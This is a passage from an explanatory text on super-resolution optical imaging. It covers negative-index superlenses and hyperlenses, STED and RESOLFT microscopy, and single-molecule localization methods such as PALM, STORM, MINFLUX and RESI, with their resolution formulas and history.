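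Pendry answered the second objection in *Comment on "Left-Handed Materials Do Not Make a Perfect Lens"*. Absorption removes the infinite energy because it stops the slab from amplifying the finest details. The slab still amplifies coarser details, and the change from amplification to decay is gradual. In *Imaging with an Almost Perfect Lens*, Merlin (2003) solved the equations for a slab whose properties differ slightly from the ideal values, and his solution supported Pendry.

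Anthony Grbic and George Eleftheriades in Toronto then tested the idea with a grid of electrical components that acts on microwaves as a negative-index slab. According to Physics World's *Beating the diffraction limit* (2004), the image was sharper than the diffraction limit allows but broader than the source, because the grid absorbed some of the signal. *Revisiting the Perfect Lens* (2008) still denied that the slab amplifies evanescent waves, but acknowledged that experiments had "quieted the controversies". García and Nieto-Vesperinas were wrong about the principle, but absorption did turn out to be the main practical problem.

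### The logarithmic cost of loss

To include absorption, physicists write ε = −1 + iδ, where δ measures the loss. From Pendry's equations for a silver film, the fraction of a pattern's amplitude that survives from object to image is

1 / [1 + (δ²/4) exp(2d/L)].

Coarse patterns have a large L and come through almost unchanged. The fraction falls to one half when exp(d/L) = 2/δ. Since L is about p/2π for a fine pattern of period p, the smallest visible detail is roughly

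p = 2πd / ln(2/δ).

Merlin found the same dependence for a small error in ε without absorption. (The 2001 preprint by Smith and colleagues has ln(1/δ), from a rougher estimate, which gives slightly coarser detail.)

For a slab 50 nm thick, the smallest detail is 314/ln 20 = 105 nm when δ = 0.1 and 314/ln 2,000 = 41 nm when δ = 0.001. A hundredfold cut in loss therefore makes the smallest detail only about two and a half times finer. Halving the detail from 105 nm requires a δ of 0.005, and halving it again requires about 0.00001.

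Making the slab thinner is far more effective, because p is proportional to d. But a thinner slab also has to be closer to the specimen. Smith and colleagues calculated that a δ of about 0.002 is enough to see detail of a tenth of a wavelength if the slab is also a tenth of a wavelength thick. If the slab is two-thirds of a wavelength thick, seeing the same detail requires a δ of no more than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which no real material will approach.

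In *Near-sighted superlens*, Podolskiy and Narimanov calculated how far the specimen can be from the lens. By their formula, a slab with a loss of 0.001 can show detail of a fifth of a wavelength in an object 0.21 wavelengths away. Reducing the loss a thousandfold extends that distance only to 0.40 wavelengths. They concluded that a superlens with very fine resolution and a working distance longer than the wavelength was practically impossible.

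### The silver superlens

In 2005 Xiang Zhang's group at Berkeley made the first silver superlens at about the same time as Richard Blaikie's group in New Zealand. *Realization of optical superlens imaging below the diffraction limit* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2005) describes the Berkeley experiment. The group cut lines into a chromium film and covered it with 40 nm of clear plastic, then 35 nm of silver, then a photoresist, a coating that records light as a change in its solubility. They shone 365 nm light through the chromium and developed the resist.

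The silver had to be very smooth, so the group levelled the plastic until its bumps were less than 1 nm high. They wanted a thinner plastic layer, but its quality deteriorated below 40 nm. Relative to this plastic, silver has a δ of about 0.11, so the formula gives a smallest detail of 75 nm for a 35 nm film. Using the actual layers, Lee and colleagues calculated a limit of about 91 nm.

The first experiments resolved lines 60 nm wide that repeated every 120 nm, and the group later resolved lines that repeated every 100 nm. They also imaged the word "NANO", written in lines 40 nm wide. The lines in the image were under 90 nm wide with the silver and about 320 nm wide without it, according to Physics World's *Superlens breaks optical barrier*.

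The control experiment is good evidence that the silver restored evanescent waves, but the gain over an ordinary microscope was modest. The group reported a resolution of a sixth of the wavelength, based on the width of one line, but by Abbe's measure it is a third. An oil lens with an NA of 1.4 has a limit of 130 nm for the same light, so the superlens improved on it by about a tenth at first and by a quarter later. The image also stayed within a fraction of a wavelength of the silver, and researchers had to read the developed resist with another instrument, such as an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip.

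### Hyperlenses

An ordinary microscope can pick up the detail only if the lens also turns the evanescent waves into waves that travel. *Theory of optical imaging beyond the diffraction limit with a far-field superlens* (Durant, Liu and colleagues, 2005) proposed doing this with a corrugated silver film. In simulations, this design recovered lines 40 nm wide with a 30 nm gap, using 376 nm light.

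A hyperlens does it with many thin layers of metal and insulator. Together they behave like a material with a positive permittivity ε₁ along the layers and a negative one, −ε₂, across them. In air, fine detail cannot travel because q², the square of the wave's outward spatial frequency, is negative when the period p is short. In the layered material, q instead satisfies

q²/ε₁ − 1/(ε₂p²) = 1/λ².

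Here q² is positive however small p is, so even very fine detail can travel. The layers curve round the object in a half-cylinder. As the wave moves outwards, the pattern keeps the same number of repeats around the curve, so their spacing grows with the radius. By the time the wave leaves the layers, the pattern is coarse enough for an ordinary lens to image.

Zhang's group built a hyperlens of silver and aluminium oxide in 2007. Laser Focus World's *Optical metamaterials hyperlens becomes reality* describes a test with two lines 150 nm apart, lit at 365 nm and viewed through an objective with an NA of 1.4. The lines were distinct with the hyperlens but ran together in a control device without it. Physics World's *Magnifying superlenses show more detail than before* (2007) puts the resolution at 130 nm, which equals Abbe's limit for the objective alone at that wavelength if the light arrives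 as obliquely as possible. Igor Smolyaninov's group in Maryland reached 70 nm with a flat design made of plastic rings on a gold film.

These devices magnified in only one direction. Rho, Ye and colleagues (2010), in *Spherical hyperlens for two-dimensional sub-diffractional imaging at visible frequencies*, used a hollow hemisphere to magnify in two. They resolved holes 160 nm apart using violet light of 410 nm and an objective with an NA of 1.3, for which Abbe's limit is 158 nm. The hyperlens magnified about 2.1 times, so it might have resolved holes closer together, down to perhaps 75 nm. A thicker one would magnify more but let less light through.

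### Attempts to offset the loss

The logarithmic formula is a conditional limit, because it assumes steady light and a material that only absorbs. *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (Miller and Monticone, 2026) lists gain, meaning a material that amplifies light, as a way around several such limits. But in simulations, *The effect of gain saturation in a gain compensated perfect lens* (2010) found that the gain runs out where the lens most depends on it. The finest details need very strong fields at the lens's exit face, and an amplifying material can supply only so much power.

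Another idea is to use light that fades steadily. Light that has spent longer in the slab has lost more to absorption, but it also entered earlier, when the source was brighter, and the two effects can cancel. In a simple model of a metal,

ε = 1 − ω₀² / [ω(ω + iγ)],

where ω is the frequency of the light, ω₀ is a constant of the metal and γ is the rate at which collisions slow its electrons. A wave whose amplitude decays at the rate γ/2 has, in mathematical terms, the complex frequency ω − iγ/2. With this in place of ω, the product in the brackets becomes ω² + γ²/4, and ε has no imaginary part. The metal then responds as if it absorbed nothing. *Ideal Optical Antimatter using Passive Lossy Materials under Complex Frequency Excitation* (2025) cites a 2012 paper by Archambault, Besbes and Greffet that had already considered a superlens with time-varying light.

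Making light fade at exactly the right rate is hard. In *Overcoming losses in superlenses with synthetic waves of complex frequency*, Guan, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by measuring the image under steady light at many frequencies. A fading wave is a sum of steady ones, and the lens responds to each independently, so a computer could combine the measurements into the image that fading light would have made. The group, which included Pendry, recovered detail much finer than the wavelength.

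Researchers still disagree about how well fading light can compensate for absorption. *Theory of superlensing with complex frequency illuminations* (2025) compared a lossy slab in fading light with a lossless one. The two nearly matched at a wavelength of 11.5 μm but differed widely for fine detail at 11.0 μm. The paper calls the match at 11.5 μm fortuitous and concludes that fading light cannot rigorously compensate for absorption. *Revealing Sharp Spectral Features with Complex Frequency Excitations* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on "high-order" compensation in metal-based metamaterials, as well as earlier uses in molecular sensing. None of these results gives the lens a long working distance.

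A computer can also correct an ordinary superlens image directly, by boosting each pattern to make up for what the lens lost. With d = 50 nm and δ = 0.1, an 80 nm pattern keeps 13 per cent of its amplitude, which is easy to correct in a bright image. A 50 nm pattern keeps only 0.14 per cent, so the computer would have to amplify it about 700 times, along with the noise. If shot noise dominates, offsetting the added noise takes about half a million times as much light.

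### Distance and competition

Guan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that losses had long hindered the widespread use of superlenses. Loss explains why silver films stopped at about 100 nm instead of reaching 10 nm. It explains less well why biologists showed little interest, since many of them would have welcomed a resolution of 100 nm in 2005.

For them, the larger problem was probably distance. The Berkeley superlens imaged objects 40 nm from the silver, and a typical animal cell is 10,000 nm or more across. At best, such a lens could show the part of the cell pressed against it. In a flat superlens, this restriction comes partly from loss, because a slab that absorbed no light could be thick and sit farther from the object. Even a perfect hyperlens would have to be close, because it can carry only the waves that reach its inner surface, and the wave from a 100 nm pattern weakens by a factor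 of e every 16 nm on the way there. Smolyaninov told Physics World that the real challenge would be finding the sample, since anything slightly out of focus would be invisible.

In *Far-Field Optical Hyperlens Magnifying Sub-Diffraction-Limited Objects*, Liu, Lee and colleagues hoped their device would lead to real-time imaging of biological molecules, and Rho and colleagues hoped to see them in living cells. Both groups tested their lenses on shapes cut into metal, while biologists were already using fluorescence to study real cells. Structured illumination, which doubled resolution in the same year as Pendry's paper, shows detail of about 90 nm inside living cells. Other fluorescence methods soon reached a few tens of nanometres. On hard surfaces, a scattering tip must come as close to the sample as a superlens but resolves 10 nm or less, so the superlens's main advantage there is capturing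 the whole image at once.

Superlenses may suit chip-making better than microscopy. The Berkeley group shone ultraviolet light through a mask onto photoresist, which is how manufacturers already print circuits. In 2005 Physics World suggested chip-making and optical data storage as possible applications.

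## STED microscopy: switching molecules off with light

The fluorescence methods that overtook the superlens kept much the same optics but changed how the fluorophores behave. The first was stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy. A STED microscope uses an ordinary lens to focus light into a spot about 200 nm wide, no smaller than Abbe's formula allows. It then forces most of the fluorophores in the spot to stay dark, so only a small group at the centre can shine. Any fluorescence that reaches the detector must come from that group, which may occupy a region only 20 nm across.

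### One cycle of a STED microscope

A fluorophore in its ground state emits no light. When it absorbs a photon, it moves to an excited state, and it normally returns within a few nanoseconds by emitting a photon. But a passing photon of suitable wavelength can make the excited molecule drop to the ground state at once and emit a second photon with the same wavelength and direction. This is called stimulated emission, and lasers use it to amplify light. A filter blocks that wavelength from the detector, so the molecule contributes nothing to the image.

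Each cycle starts with a short pulse that excites the fluorophores throughout the spot. The depletion pulse follows after a delay, which *Comparison and progress review of various super-resolution fluorescence imaging techniques* gives as about 200 picoseconds. This second pulse has a longer wavelength and is shaped like a ring with a dark centre. To make the ring, the beam passes through a spiral plate, which delays the light by an amount that increases around the beam from zero to one wavelength. Light from opposite sides of the lens then reaches the centre half a wavelength out of step and cancels.

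Under the ring, stimulated emission sends the molecules back to the ground state. The depletion photons carry too little energy to excite them again easily. Laser Focus World's *Confocal microscopy: stimulated emission breaks resolution barriers* adds that the molecules land in an upper vibrational level of the ground state, which also helps stop the same beam from re-exciting them. The molecules at the dark centre remain excited. Over the next few nanoseconds they fluoresce, and the detector counts their photons. After a number of these cycles, the microscope moves both beams a few nanometres and starts again. The laser in an early experiment fired 76 million pulses a second, which left 13 nanoseconds for each cycle.

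### How the spot shrinks

Diffraction also blurs the ring, so focusing harder can't narrow its dark centre. Raising the ring's power shrinks the area that still glows, because a stronger ring switches off molecules closer to its centre.

In the simplest model, where the depletion light has intensity i, the fraction of molecules that stay bright is

1/(1 + i/Is).

Is, the saturation intensity, is the intensity that switches off half the molecules, and it depends on the fluorophore. Near the dark centre, i grows as the square of the distance x. If D is Abbe's distance, λ/(2NA), and I is the intensity at the crest of the ring, a reasonable approximation is

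i = I(2x/D)².

The bright region ends roughly where i = Is, at x = (D/2)√(Is/I). Its full width is twice that, or D/√(I/Is). With the ring turned off, this would be infinite, although the excitation spot is itself only about D wide. A formula that covers both cases is

d = λ / (2NA √(1 + I/Is)).

A 200 nm spot shrinks to 100 nm when I/Is = 3, to 20 nm when I/Is = 99, and to 2 nm when I/Is = 9,999. Once the ring is strong, halving the spot size takes four times as much light. That is a large increase, but halving the smallest detail a superlens can resolve requires cutting its loss by a far larger factor.

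The formula still contains Abbe's λ/(2NA), so a shorter wavelength or a wider lens still improves the resolution in proportion. The square root appears because STED drops Abbe's assumption that the specimen responds in proportion to the light. If the ring dimmed the molecules in proportion to its intensity, the bright region would be the product of two diffraction-limited patterns and could contain no detail finer than λ/(4NA), the limit that structured illumination reaches. But once a molecule is completely off, more light has no further effect on it. As the ring gets brighter, it switches molecules off completely over more of its area, and the change from bright to dark is confined to a narrower zone around the centre.

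STED also drops the assumption that all the details of the specimen shine at once. When two molecules are 30 nm apart, the ring keeps one dark while the other shines, and the molecules swap roles as the beams move. The position of the beams determines where a photon came from, so the detector doesn't need to measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Nanoscopy with Focused Light* (2014), Stefan Hell pointed out that if the other molecules are truly dark, a single photon is enough to show that a molecule is present at the centre. The finest detail the method can resolve is then a single molecule.

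### From a textbook to a working microscope

As a student in Heidelberg in the late 1980s, Hell reasoned that physics had discovered so much since 1873 that at least one phenomenon should let a microscope with ordinary lenses get past the diffraction limit. This argument proves very little, since physics had discovered just as much since the laws of thermodynamics without bringing perpetual motion any closer. But it gave him a reason to search his textbooks. His first attempt was the 4Pi microscope, in which two lenses face each other and focus on the same point. It improved resolution in depth three- to fourfold but did not break the limit. He concluded that rearranging lenses would not be enough and began to look at the states of the molecules.

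On Saturday 6 November 1993, in Turku, Finland, Stefan Hell was browsing Rodney Loudon's *The Quantum Theory of Light* when he came to a page on stimulated emission. A few weeks earlier he had considered exciting the molecules a second time with slightly offset beams. He now saw that he could de-excite them instead, and he quickly estimated a resolution of 30 to 35 nm. According to Deffke's *Outsmarting optical boundaries*, he told his boss on Monday that it worked, and his boss replied that it worked "on paper".

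Jan Wichmann, a physics student, came to Turku for two weeks to model the idea numerically. Hell and Wichmann's *Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission* (1994) predicted a far-field resolution of 35 nm. Hell filled the paper with realistic numbers because he had no senior scientist backing him and feared that readers would reject it outright.

No other laboratory tried it. Hell gives two reasons in *Stefan W. Hell*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation. Near-field microscopy was already producing striking results, and earlier proposals for getting past the limit in the far field had been either impractical or limited to a twofold improvement. The most prominent of these came from Giuliano Toraldo di Francia and W. Lukosz. Toraldo di Francia's filters, for example, narrowed the centre of the spot but sent more and more of the light into the area around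 it. Given that record, it was reasonable to expect the next proposal to disappoint too. Hell answered that each earlier scheme had contained a basic physical oversight and that he could find none in his own, so any problems would be technical.

His second proposal met the same reception. *Ground-state-depletion fluorescence microscopy* (Hell and Kroug, 1995) suggested putting the molecules in a long-lived dark state, which needs much less light. According to Hell, the editor of a general physics journal had sent the idea to three experts in near-field microscopy. Only one replied, and unfavourably, and the editor asked for an experiment, which Hell couldn't afford. A European agency turned down his application to build a STED microscope, and he partly funded his work with $100,000 from a Finnish company that licensed his 4Pi patent. This is all his own account, written after he won the Nobel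 Prize, and the editor may remember it differently.

Experiments in Turku in 1995 showed indirectly that a depletion beam narrowed the region of fluorescence, but Hell did not write them up. The first published demonstration came after he moved to Göttingen. Klar and Hell (1999), in *Subdiffraction resolution in far-field fluorescence microscopy*, used a single depletion beam, offset so that it cut off one edge of the spot. The resolution improved from 150 ± 8 nm to 106 ± 8 nm. This was a smaller gain than structured illumination achieved at about the same time, and the case for STED still depended on the formula.

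A year later, *Fluorescence microscopy with diffraction resolution barrier broken by stimulated emission* (Klar, Jakobs and colleagues, 2000) described a depletion beam shaped to act on all sides of the spot. The beam cut the spot's depth by up to a factor of six and roughly halved its width, leaving a nearly round region 90 to 110 nm across. Klar and colleagues put its volume at one-eighteenth that of a confocal microscope's spot. They also imaged live yeast and bacteria. *Nature* and *Science* both declined the paper without sending it to reviewers, reportedly because it revealed no new biology, which was true at the time.

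STED's biological results came later. By 2014 Hell put its standard resolution at 20 to 40 nm, depending on the fluorophore and its surroundings. STED images showed the eight subunits of a single nuclear pore. They also showed that the surface protein Env on HIV gathers in one place when the virus is ready to infect a cell. HIV particles are about 140 nm wide, and an ordinary fluorescence microscope shows them as blurs.

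STED's finest results come from colour centres in diamond, fluorescent defects formed by a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal. Light can switch them on and off almost without limit, whereas no dye in a cell would survive for long under the intense light used to get these results. Using 775 nm depletion light, Hell's group narrowed the region of emission to 2.4 nm, about 1/320 of the wavelength. By the formula, narrowing a 200 nm spot this far would take a ring about 7,000 times brighter than Is. The group could use a dimmer ring because its solid immersion lens raised the numerical aperture, which made the starting spot smaller.

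### Why cells do not show 2 nm detail

Hell puts the saturation intensity (Is) for STED in the range of megawatts per square centimetre. With an Is of one megawatt per square centimetre, a resolution of 20 nm requires about 100 megawatts per square centimetre at the crest of the ring, a billion times the intensity of full sunlight.

Scanning makes the problem worse. If the ring is 400 nm across and the beams move in 10 nm steps, one pass over a small area puts each molecule under the ring at more than a thousand positions and in the 20 nm centre at about three. The molecule has to survive all that exposure to deliver a few photons. Many fluorophores bleach first, meaning they break down chemically and never shine again. The small centre also has only a hundredth of the area of the original spot, so fewer molecules supply the signal at each position.

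For these reasons, *Comparison and progress review* puts the usual resolution in biological samples at 30 to 80 nm, a more cautious range than Hell's. It also notes that the depletion light is typically about a hundred times as strong as the excitation light, and that damage to living cells remains a problem. Some silicon-containing rhodamine dyes keep nearly 70 per cent of their signal after 1,500 seconds of STED imaging, but fluorescent proteins, which cells can make themselves, still bleach too quickly for long recordings. Hell's group improved on conventional resolution three- to fourfold in the brain of a living mouse, compared with about tenfold in their best cell images.

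The centre of the ring must also be very dark. If misalignment, or distortion by a thick specimen, leaves the centre with 1 per cent of the crest intensity, then at I/Is = 99 the light there is close to Is, and about half the molecules that should shine go dark. At I/Is = 9,999, the light there is about 100 times Is, and only 1 per cent of them still shine. Beyond some point, a stronger ring removes the signal faster than it sharpens the image.

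### Slower switches and weaker light

Critics often raised the intensity problem, and Hell's response was to look for a different switch. Any molecule will do if light can move it back and forth between a bright state and a dark one. The light has to switch the molecule before it returns by itself, so a state that lasts longer needs less light. If σ is the cross-section, the effective area that the molecule presents to the light, and τ is the lifetime of the state, the required number of photons per unit area per second is about

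1/(στ).

The excited state that STED empties lasts nanoseconds. Ground-state depletion uses dark states that last microseconds, so the saturation intensity, Is, falls to kilowatts per square centimetre. Some fluorescent proteins change shape when they absorb light, and the new shape, which may be dark, lasts for milliseconds or longer. Switching these proteins takes only watts per square centimetre, about a million times less than STED requires.

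In *Strategy for far-field optical imaging and writing without diffraction limit*, Hell (2004) set out this general version, which he named RESOLFT, for "reversible saturable optical fluorescence transitions". The resolution formula is the same, with a much smaller Is. A year earlier, he had sent *Nature* a short article urging chemists to design switchable labels for microscopy, but all three reviewers rejected it.

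RESOLFT needs so little light that a microscope can spread it over a wide field. One instrument used about 114,000 dark centres at once and imaged a living cell in two seconds. The centres only have to be farther apart than the diffraction limit, so that a camera can tell their signals apart. But RESOLFT switches molecules more slowly than stimulated emission does, and it needs special labels that survive repeated switching, while stimulated emission works on almost any fluorophore.

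Hell's general principle is that two neighbouring molecules can be told apart, however close they are, if they are in different states while the detector is collecting light. STED uses a fluorescent state and a dark one, but he suggests that differences in absorption or scattering might also work if someone finds a suitable switch. Other methods let molecules switch on at random instead of having the experimenter choose which ones are on. Resolution in all these methods depends heavily on the label, and Hell remarked that the problem had passed from lens makers, who once dominated the field, to chemists.

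### Saturated structured illumination

Mats Gustafsson's *Nonlinear structured-illumination microscopy* (2005) applied the same kind of nonlinear response to striped light, using the simplest nonlinearity, saturation. A fluorophore cannot emit more than about one photon per excited-state lifetime, so its brightness levels off above a certain light intensity. Under intense striped light, the bright bands of fluorescence become broad and flat, and the dark lines between them become very narrow. These lines serve the same purpose as the small region at the dark centre of the STED beam, except that the STED region fluoresces and the lines do not.

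A pattern with such sharp lines contains harmonics, which are finer stripes at two, three or more times the original spatial frequency f₁. Each of them makes moiré fringes with the specimen, just as the original stripes do. If the mth multiple is strong enough to use, the finest visible detail has a frequency of

f = 2NA/λ + mf₁.

Gustafsson's stripes were 200 nm apart, a frequency of 5 per μm, and he used multiples of that frequency up to the fourth, 20 per μm. His lens had an NA of 1.4 and collected light of about 600 nm, so the cutoff was about 4.6 per μm without the stripes and 4.6 + 20 = 24.6 per μm with them, a repeat distance of 41 nm. He needed nine pictures at each of 12 angles to separate the overlapping patterns, or 108 in all, compared with nine in all for ordinary structured illumination. He achieved a resolution finer than 50 nm.

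The specimen was fluorescent plastic beads, which are much brighter and tougher than labelled proteins. Higher multiples are progressively weaker, and bleaching limits how much light you can collect to lift them above the noise.

Only some nonlinear responses remove the limit. If brightness depends on the square of the intensity, as when a molecule must absorb two photons at once, the pattern gains only one new harmonic. Manton (2022), in *Answering some questions about structured illumination microscopy*, therefore stresses that unlimited resolution requires a response that no polynomial describes exactly. Saturation and the switching in STED both meet this condition.

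Switchable proteins can also saturate in weak light, so the method can be used on living cells. Li, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Nonlinear Structured Illumination Microscopy with rsEGFP2*, used one of these proteins to image actin, part of the cell's skeleton, in live human cells. Their method has no resolution limit in theory, but they reached just under 80 nm, compared with about 100 nm for ordinary structured illumination.

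## Locating single molecules: PALM, STORM and MINFLUX

In STED, the experimenter chooses which fluorophores shine by steering the beams. In 2006, three American groups published a different approach. They switched on a few fluorophores at random, photographed them and calculated where each one was. By repeating this many times, they built up an image with far finer detail than any single photograph. The best-known versions are photoactivated localization microscopy (PALM) and stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy (STORM). Both use an ordinary lens and a sensitive camera, without the ring-shaped beam or extreme intensities of STED. But each molecule's position has to be calculated from the limited number of photons it emits, so resolution depends largely on how many of them the camera collects.

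### Building an image from scattered spots

Nearly all the fluorophores start dark. A weak pulse of light, often violet, gives each one a small chance of switching on. A laser of another colour makes the active ones fluoresce, and the camera records them as separate blurred spots about 250 nm wide. Software fits a smooth peak to each spot, stores the position of its centre and discards spots that are too wide or lopsided to come from one molecule. The active molecules then bleach or go dark, and the next pulse switches on a few others. Finally, the software plots all the stored positions on one map.

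Active molecules must be rare, because two that shine within the same spot would be recorded as one molecule at a false position between them. If labels sit 10 nm apart on a surface, a square 250 nm on a side holds 625 of them. With an average of 0.1 molecules on at a time in each square, about 5 per cent of the spots still come from two or more molecules. Recording every label once then takes around 6,250 frames, or 52 minutes at half a second per frame.

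### How precisely a camera can locate a molecule

The spot from one molecule has a standard deviation s of about 100 nm, so averaging the positions of N photons locates the molecule with a standard error of

σ = s/√N.

If a single photon gives a molecule's position with an error of about 100 nm, averaging 1,000 photons reduces the error to 100/√1,000, or about 3 nm. The average is more precise because errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

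No cleverer calculation can beat the average here, because of the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can reach from given data. To find the bound, one works out how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown quantity. If the molecule is at x₀ and the spot has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) profile, the probability that a photon lands at x is proportional to

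exp[−(x − x₀)²/2s²].

The logarithm of this probability changes with x₀ at the rate (x − x₀)/s². The average square of that rate, called the Fisher information, is 1/s² for one photon and N/s² for N photons. The Cramér-Rao bound for N photons is the inverse of their Fisher information, s²/N, which equals the variance of the average of their positions.

The bound does not cover errors that shift every measurement in the same direction. For example, a molecule that can't rotate emits more light in some directions than in others. *Nanometer resolution imaging and tracking of fluorescent molecules with minimal photon fluxes* (Balzarotti, Eilers and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that this can shift the measured position by tens of nanometres. The bound also changes with the kind of measurement the experimenter makes.

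A real camera has pixels, and some of the light it records comes from elsewhere. In 2002 Russell Thompson, Daniel Larson and Watt Webb published an approximate formula that includes both effects:

σ² = (s² + a²/12)/N + 8πs⁴b²/(a²N²).

Here a is the width of a pixel, scaled to the specimen, and b is the background noise in each pixel, in photons. The a²/12 term appears because the camera records only which pixel a photon hit. If a is 100 nm, this term raises the error by just 4 per cent. Background matters more, especially for faint molecules, because its term falls as 1/N². With ten background photons per pixel, the error for 1,000 photons rises from 3.3 to 3.7 nm, but for 100 photons it rises from 10 to 19 nm. Kim Mortensen and colleagues later showed that the usual least-squares fit can give an error about a third larger than this formula predicts, while a maximum-likelihood fit comes close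 to the Cramér-Rao bound.

### From single molecules to the papers of 2006

The square-root rule was known long before 2006, and Balzarotti and colleagues cite a 1930 book by Werner Heisenberg for it. In 2003, Ahmet Yildiz and colleagues located single dyes to 1.5 nm while following the steps of a motor protein. Their dyes were far apart, but to map a dense structure, microscopists also needed a way to keep neighbouring molecules dark.

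The necessary discoveries came from people studying single molecules for their own sake. In 1989 W. E. Moerner and Lothar Kador, at IBM in California, detected a single dye molecule in a very cold crystal by the light it absorbed. In 1997 Moerner, Robert Dickson and their colleagues watched single molecules of a variant of green fluorescent protein blink on and off at room temperature. The molecules eventually stayed dark, but violet light could make them glow again. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz published a version of the protein they had engineered to stay dark until violet light activates it.

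Eric Betzig imaged single molecules with a near-field probe in 1993. Two years later he proposed locating neighbouring molecules separately by using some measurable difference between them. He had no practical way to make them differ in a cell, and left academic science to work for his father's machine-tool company. When he heard about the activatable proteins in 2005, he and his friend Harald Hess built a microscope in Hess's living room.

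Betzig and colleagues used PALM to image proteins in thin slices of lysosomes and mitochondria, two kinds of compartment inside cells, and near the surface of whole, chemically fixed cells. They located molecules to within 2 to 25 nm, depending on brightness, and each image took 2 to 12 hours. Michael Rust, Mark Bates and Xiaowei Zhuang at Harvard introduced STORM using pairs of dyes. Red light switched one dye off, and green light absorbed by its partner switched it back on. The team reached a resolution of about 20 nm in minutes, but on protein-coated rings of DNA fixed to glass, which are much easier to image than a cell.

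Samuel Hess (no relation to Harald), Thanu Girirajan and Michael Mason in Maine imaged activatable green fluorescent protein on a sapphire crystal with a stepped surface. They resolved features about 86 nm wide and checked them with an atomic force microscope. This was the lowest resolution of the three, but the independent check was valuable because nobody had much experience with images of this kind. Betzig, Moerner and Hell shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

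Later work shortened the times considerably, but a dye still emits a limited number of photons before it bleaches, and halving the error takes four times as many photons. In *Ångström-resolution imaging of cell-surface glycans*, STORM located labels on the sugars coating human cells with a precision of about 10 nm, giving a resolution of about 25 nm. The resolution figure is roughly 2.35 times larger because it is the full width of the scatter at half its height, while the precision is the standard deviation.

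### MINFLUX: measuring with darkness

MINFLUX (minimal photon fluxes), which Hell's group introduced in 2016, gets more information from each photon. Like STED, it uses a ring-shaped beam with a dark centre, but the beam excites the molecule instead of switching it off. A molecule exactly at the dark centre emits nothing, and one a small distance away glows faintly, with a brightness proportional to the square of that distance. Balzarotti and colleagues imagine a demon that always places the dark centre exactly on the molecule and so follows it without using any fluorescence photons. An experimenter has to use some because they don't know where the molecule is.

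Consider one dimension, and place the dark centre first at −L/2 and then at +L/2, with the molecule somewhere between them at x. The expected photon counts in the two exposures are proportional to (x + L/2)² and (x − L/2)². If the detector actually counts n₀ and n₁, the estimated position is

x = L[1/(1 + √(n₁/n₀)) − ½].

With L = 50 nm and counts of 64 and 36, x is 3.6 nm. The molecule's orientation and overall brightness cancel out.

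The precision follows from the scatter in the counts. For a molecule at the midpoint, each of the N photons is equally likely to arrive in either exposure, so the fraction in the first one has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). That fraction changes by 2/L for each nanometre that the molecule moves. Dividing one by the other gives an error of L/(4√N). Balzarotti and colleagues' full Cramér-Rao bound for any position between the two points is

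σ(x) = [L/(4√N)] [1 + (2x/L)²].

With L = 50 nm and 100 photons, the formula gives 1.25 nm at the midpoint and 2.5 nm at either end. It does not include the wavelength. Diffraction still makes the ring hundreds of nanometres wide, but only the shape of the beam near its dark centre affects the measurement, and the experimenter chooses L.

A camera that detects N photons has an error of s/√N, where diffraction fixes s at about 100 nm. MINFLUX with L = 50 nm replaces s with 12.5 nm, so in this ideal case it needs only 1/64 as many photons for the same precision. The practical gain is smaller because locating a molecule in a plane takes at least three beam positions (the experiment used four) and there is always some background. Balzarotti and colleagues found that MINFLUX needed about 27 photons for a precision of 5 nm, compared with about 600 for an ideal camera with slight background, or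 22 times as many.

Using a small L requires already knowing roughly where the molecule is. A microscope can start with L near the diffraction limit, locate the molecule coarsely, and then move the beam positions closer together. The coarse position comes from earlier photons, so this requires no prior assumption about the specimen. L can't shrink indefinitely, because halving it cuts the molecule's fluorescence to a quarter while stray light stays the same. A stronger laser restores the signal but also strengthens the light at the centre of the ring, which is never perfectly dark. In the first experiments, the centre had just under 0.2 per cent of the peak intensity.

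Balzarotti and colleagues tested the method on DNA origami, strands of DNA folded into a designed shape that can hold dyes at known places. They used switchable dyes so that only one shone at a time. With at least 1,000 photons per molecule, they clearly separated dyes 6 nm apart, with an average precision of 1.2 nm. They calculated that the precision with a noise-free camera would have been 3.8 nm with 1,000 photons.

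They also followed ribosome subunits tagged with a fluorescent protein in living bacteria, locating each one 8,000 times a second. Each measurement used an average of nine photons and had an error of just under 48 nm. The individual positions were imprecise, but a typical track contained 742 of them, whereas a camera usually records 15 or fewer before such a protein bleaches. Scheiderer, Marin and Ries (2024), in *MINFLUX achieves molecular resolution with minimal photons*, consider tracking the area where MINFLUX most clearly outperforms cameras.

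In some cases MINFLUX can even do without switching. If two identical fluorophores a distance d apart both shine all the time, their total brightness with the dark centre at x, measured from the point midway between them, is proportional to

(x − d/2)² + (x + d/2)² = 2x² + d²/2.

The light never falls to zero, and the amount left at the midpoint gives d. Hensel, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used MINFLUX to monitor the distance between two constantly emitting fluorophores on one large molecule, with a time resolution of about a millisecond or better (*Uninterrupted optical resolution of identical point scatterers undergoing nanometric changes in distance*). Using this equation requires knowing that there are exactly two fluorophores, because background light or a third fluorophore would also keep the minimum above zero.

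### Down to ångströms

Ralf Jungmann's group in Munich reached finer detail in 2023 without a special beam. Their method, resolution enhancement by sequential imaging (RESI), builds on an earlier one called DNA-PAINT. Each target carries a short "docking" strand of DNA, and matching strands with a dye attached float in the surrounding liquid. A floating strand binds for a fraction of a second and then drifts off, so the target appears to blink. Fresh dyes keep arriving, so bleaching doesn't end the measurement, and a camera can locate the same target hundreds of times.

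Averaging K of these positions reduces the error from σ to σ/√K. But two targets 1 nm apart produce overlapping clouds of points, which makes it hard to tell which positions to average together. In RESI, neighbouring targets carry docking strands with different DNA sequences. The experimenter images one sequence, washes its dye strands away and images the next. This records the neighbouring targets' positions separately, so each target's positions can be averaged on their own.

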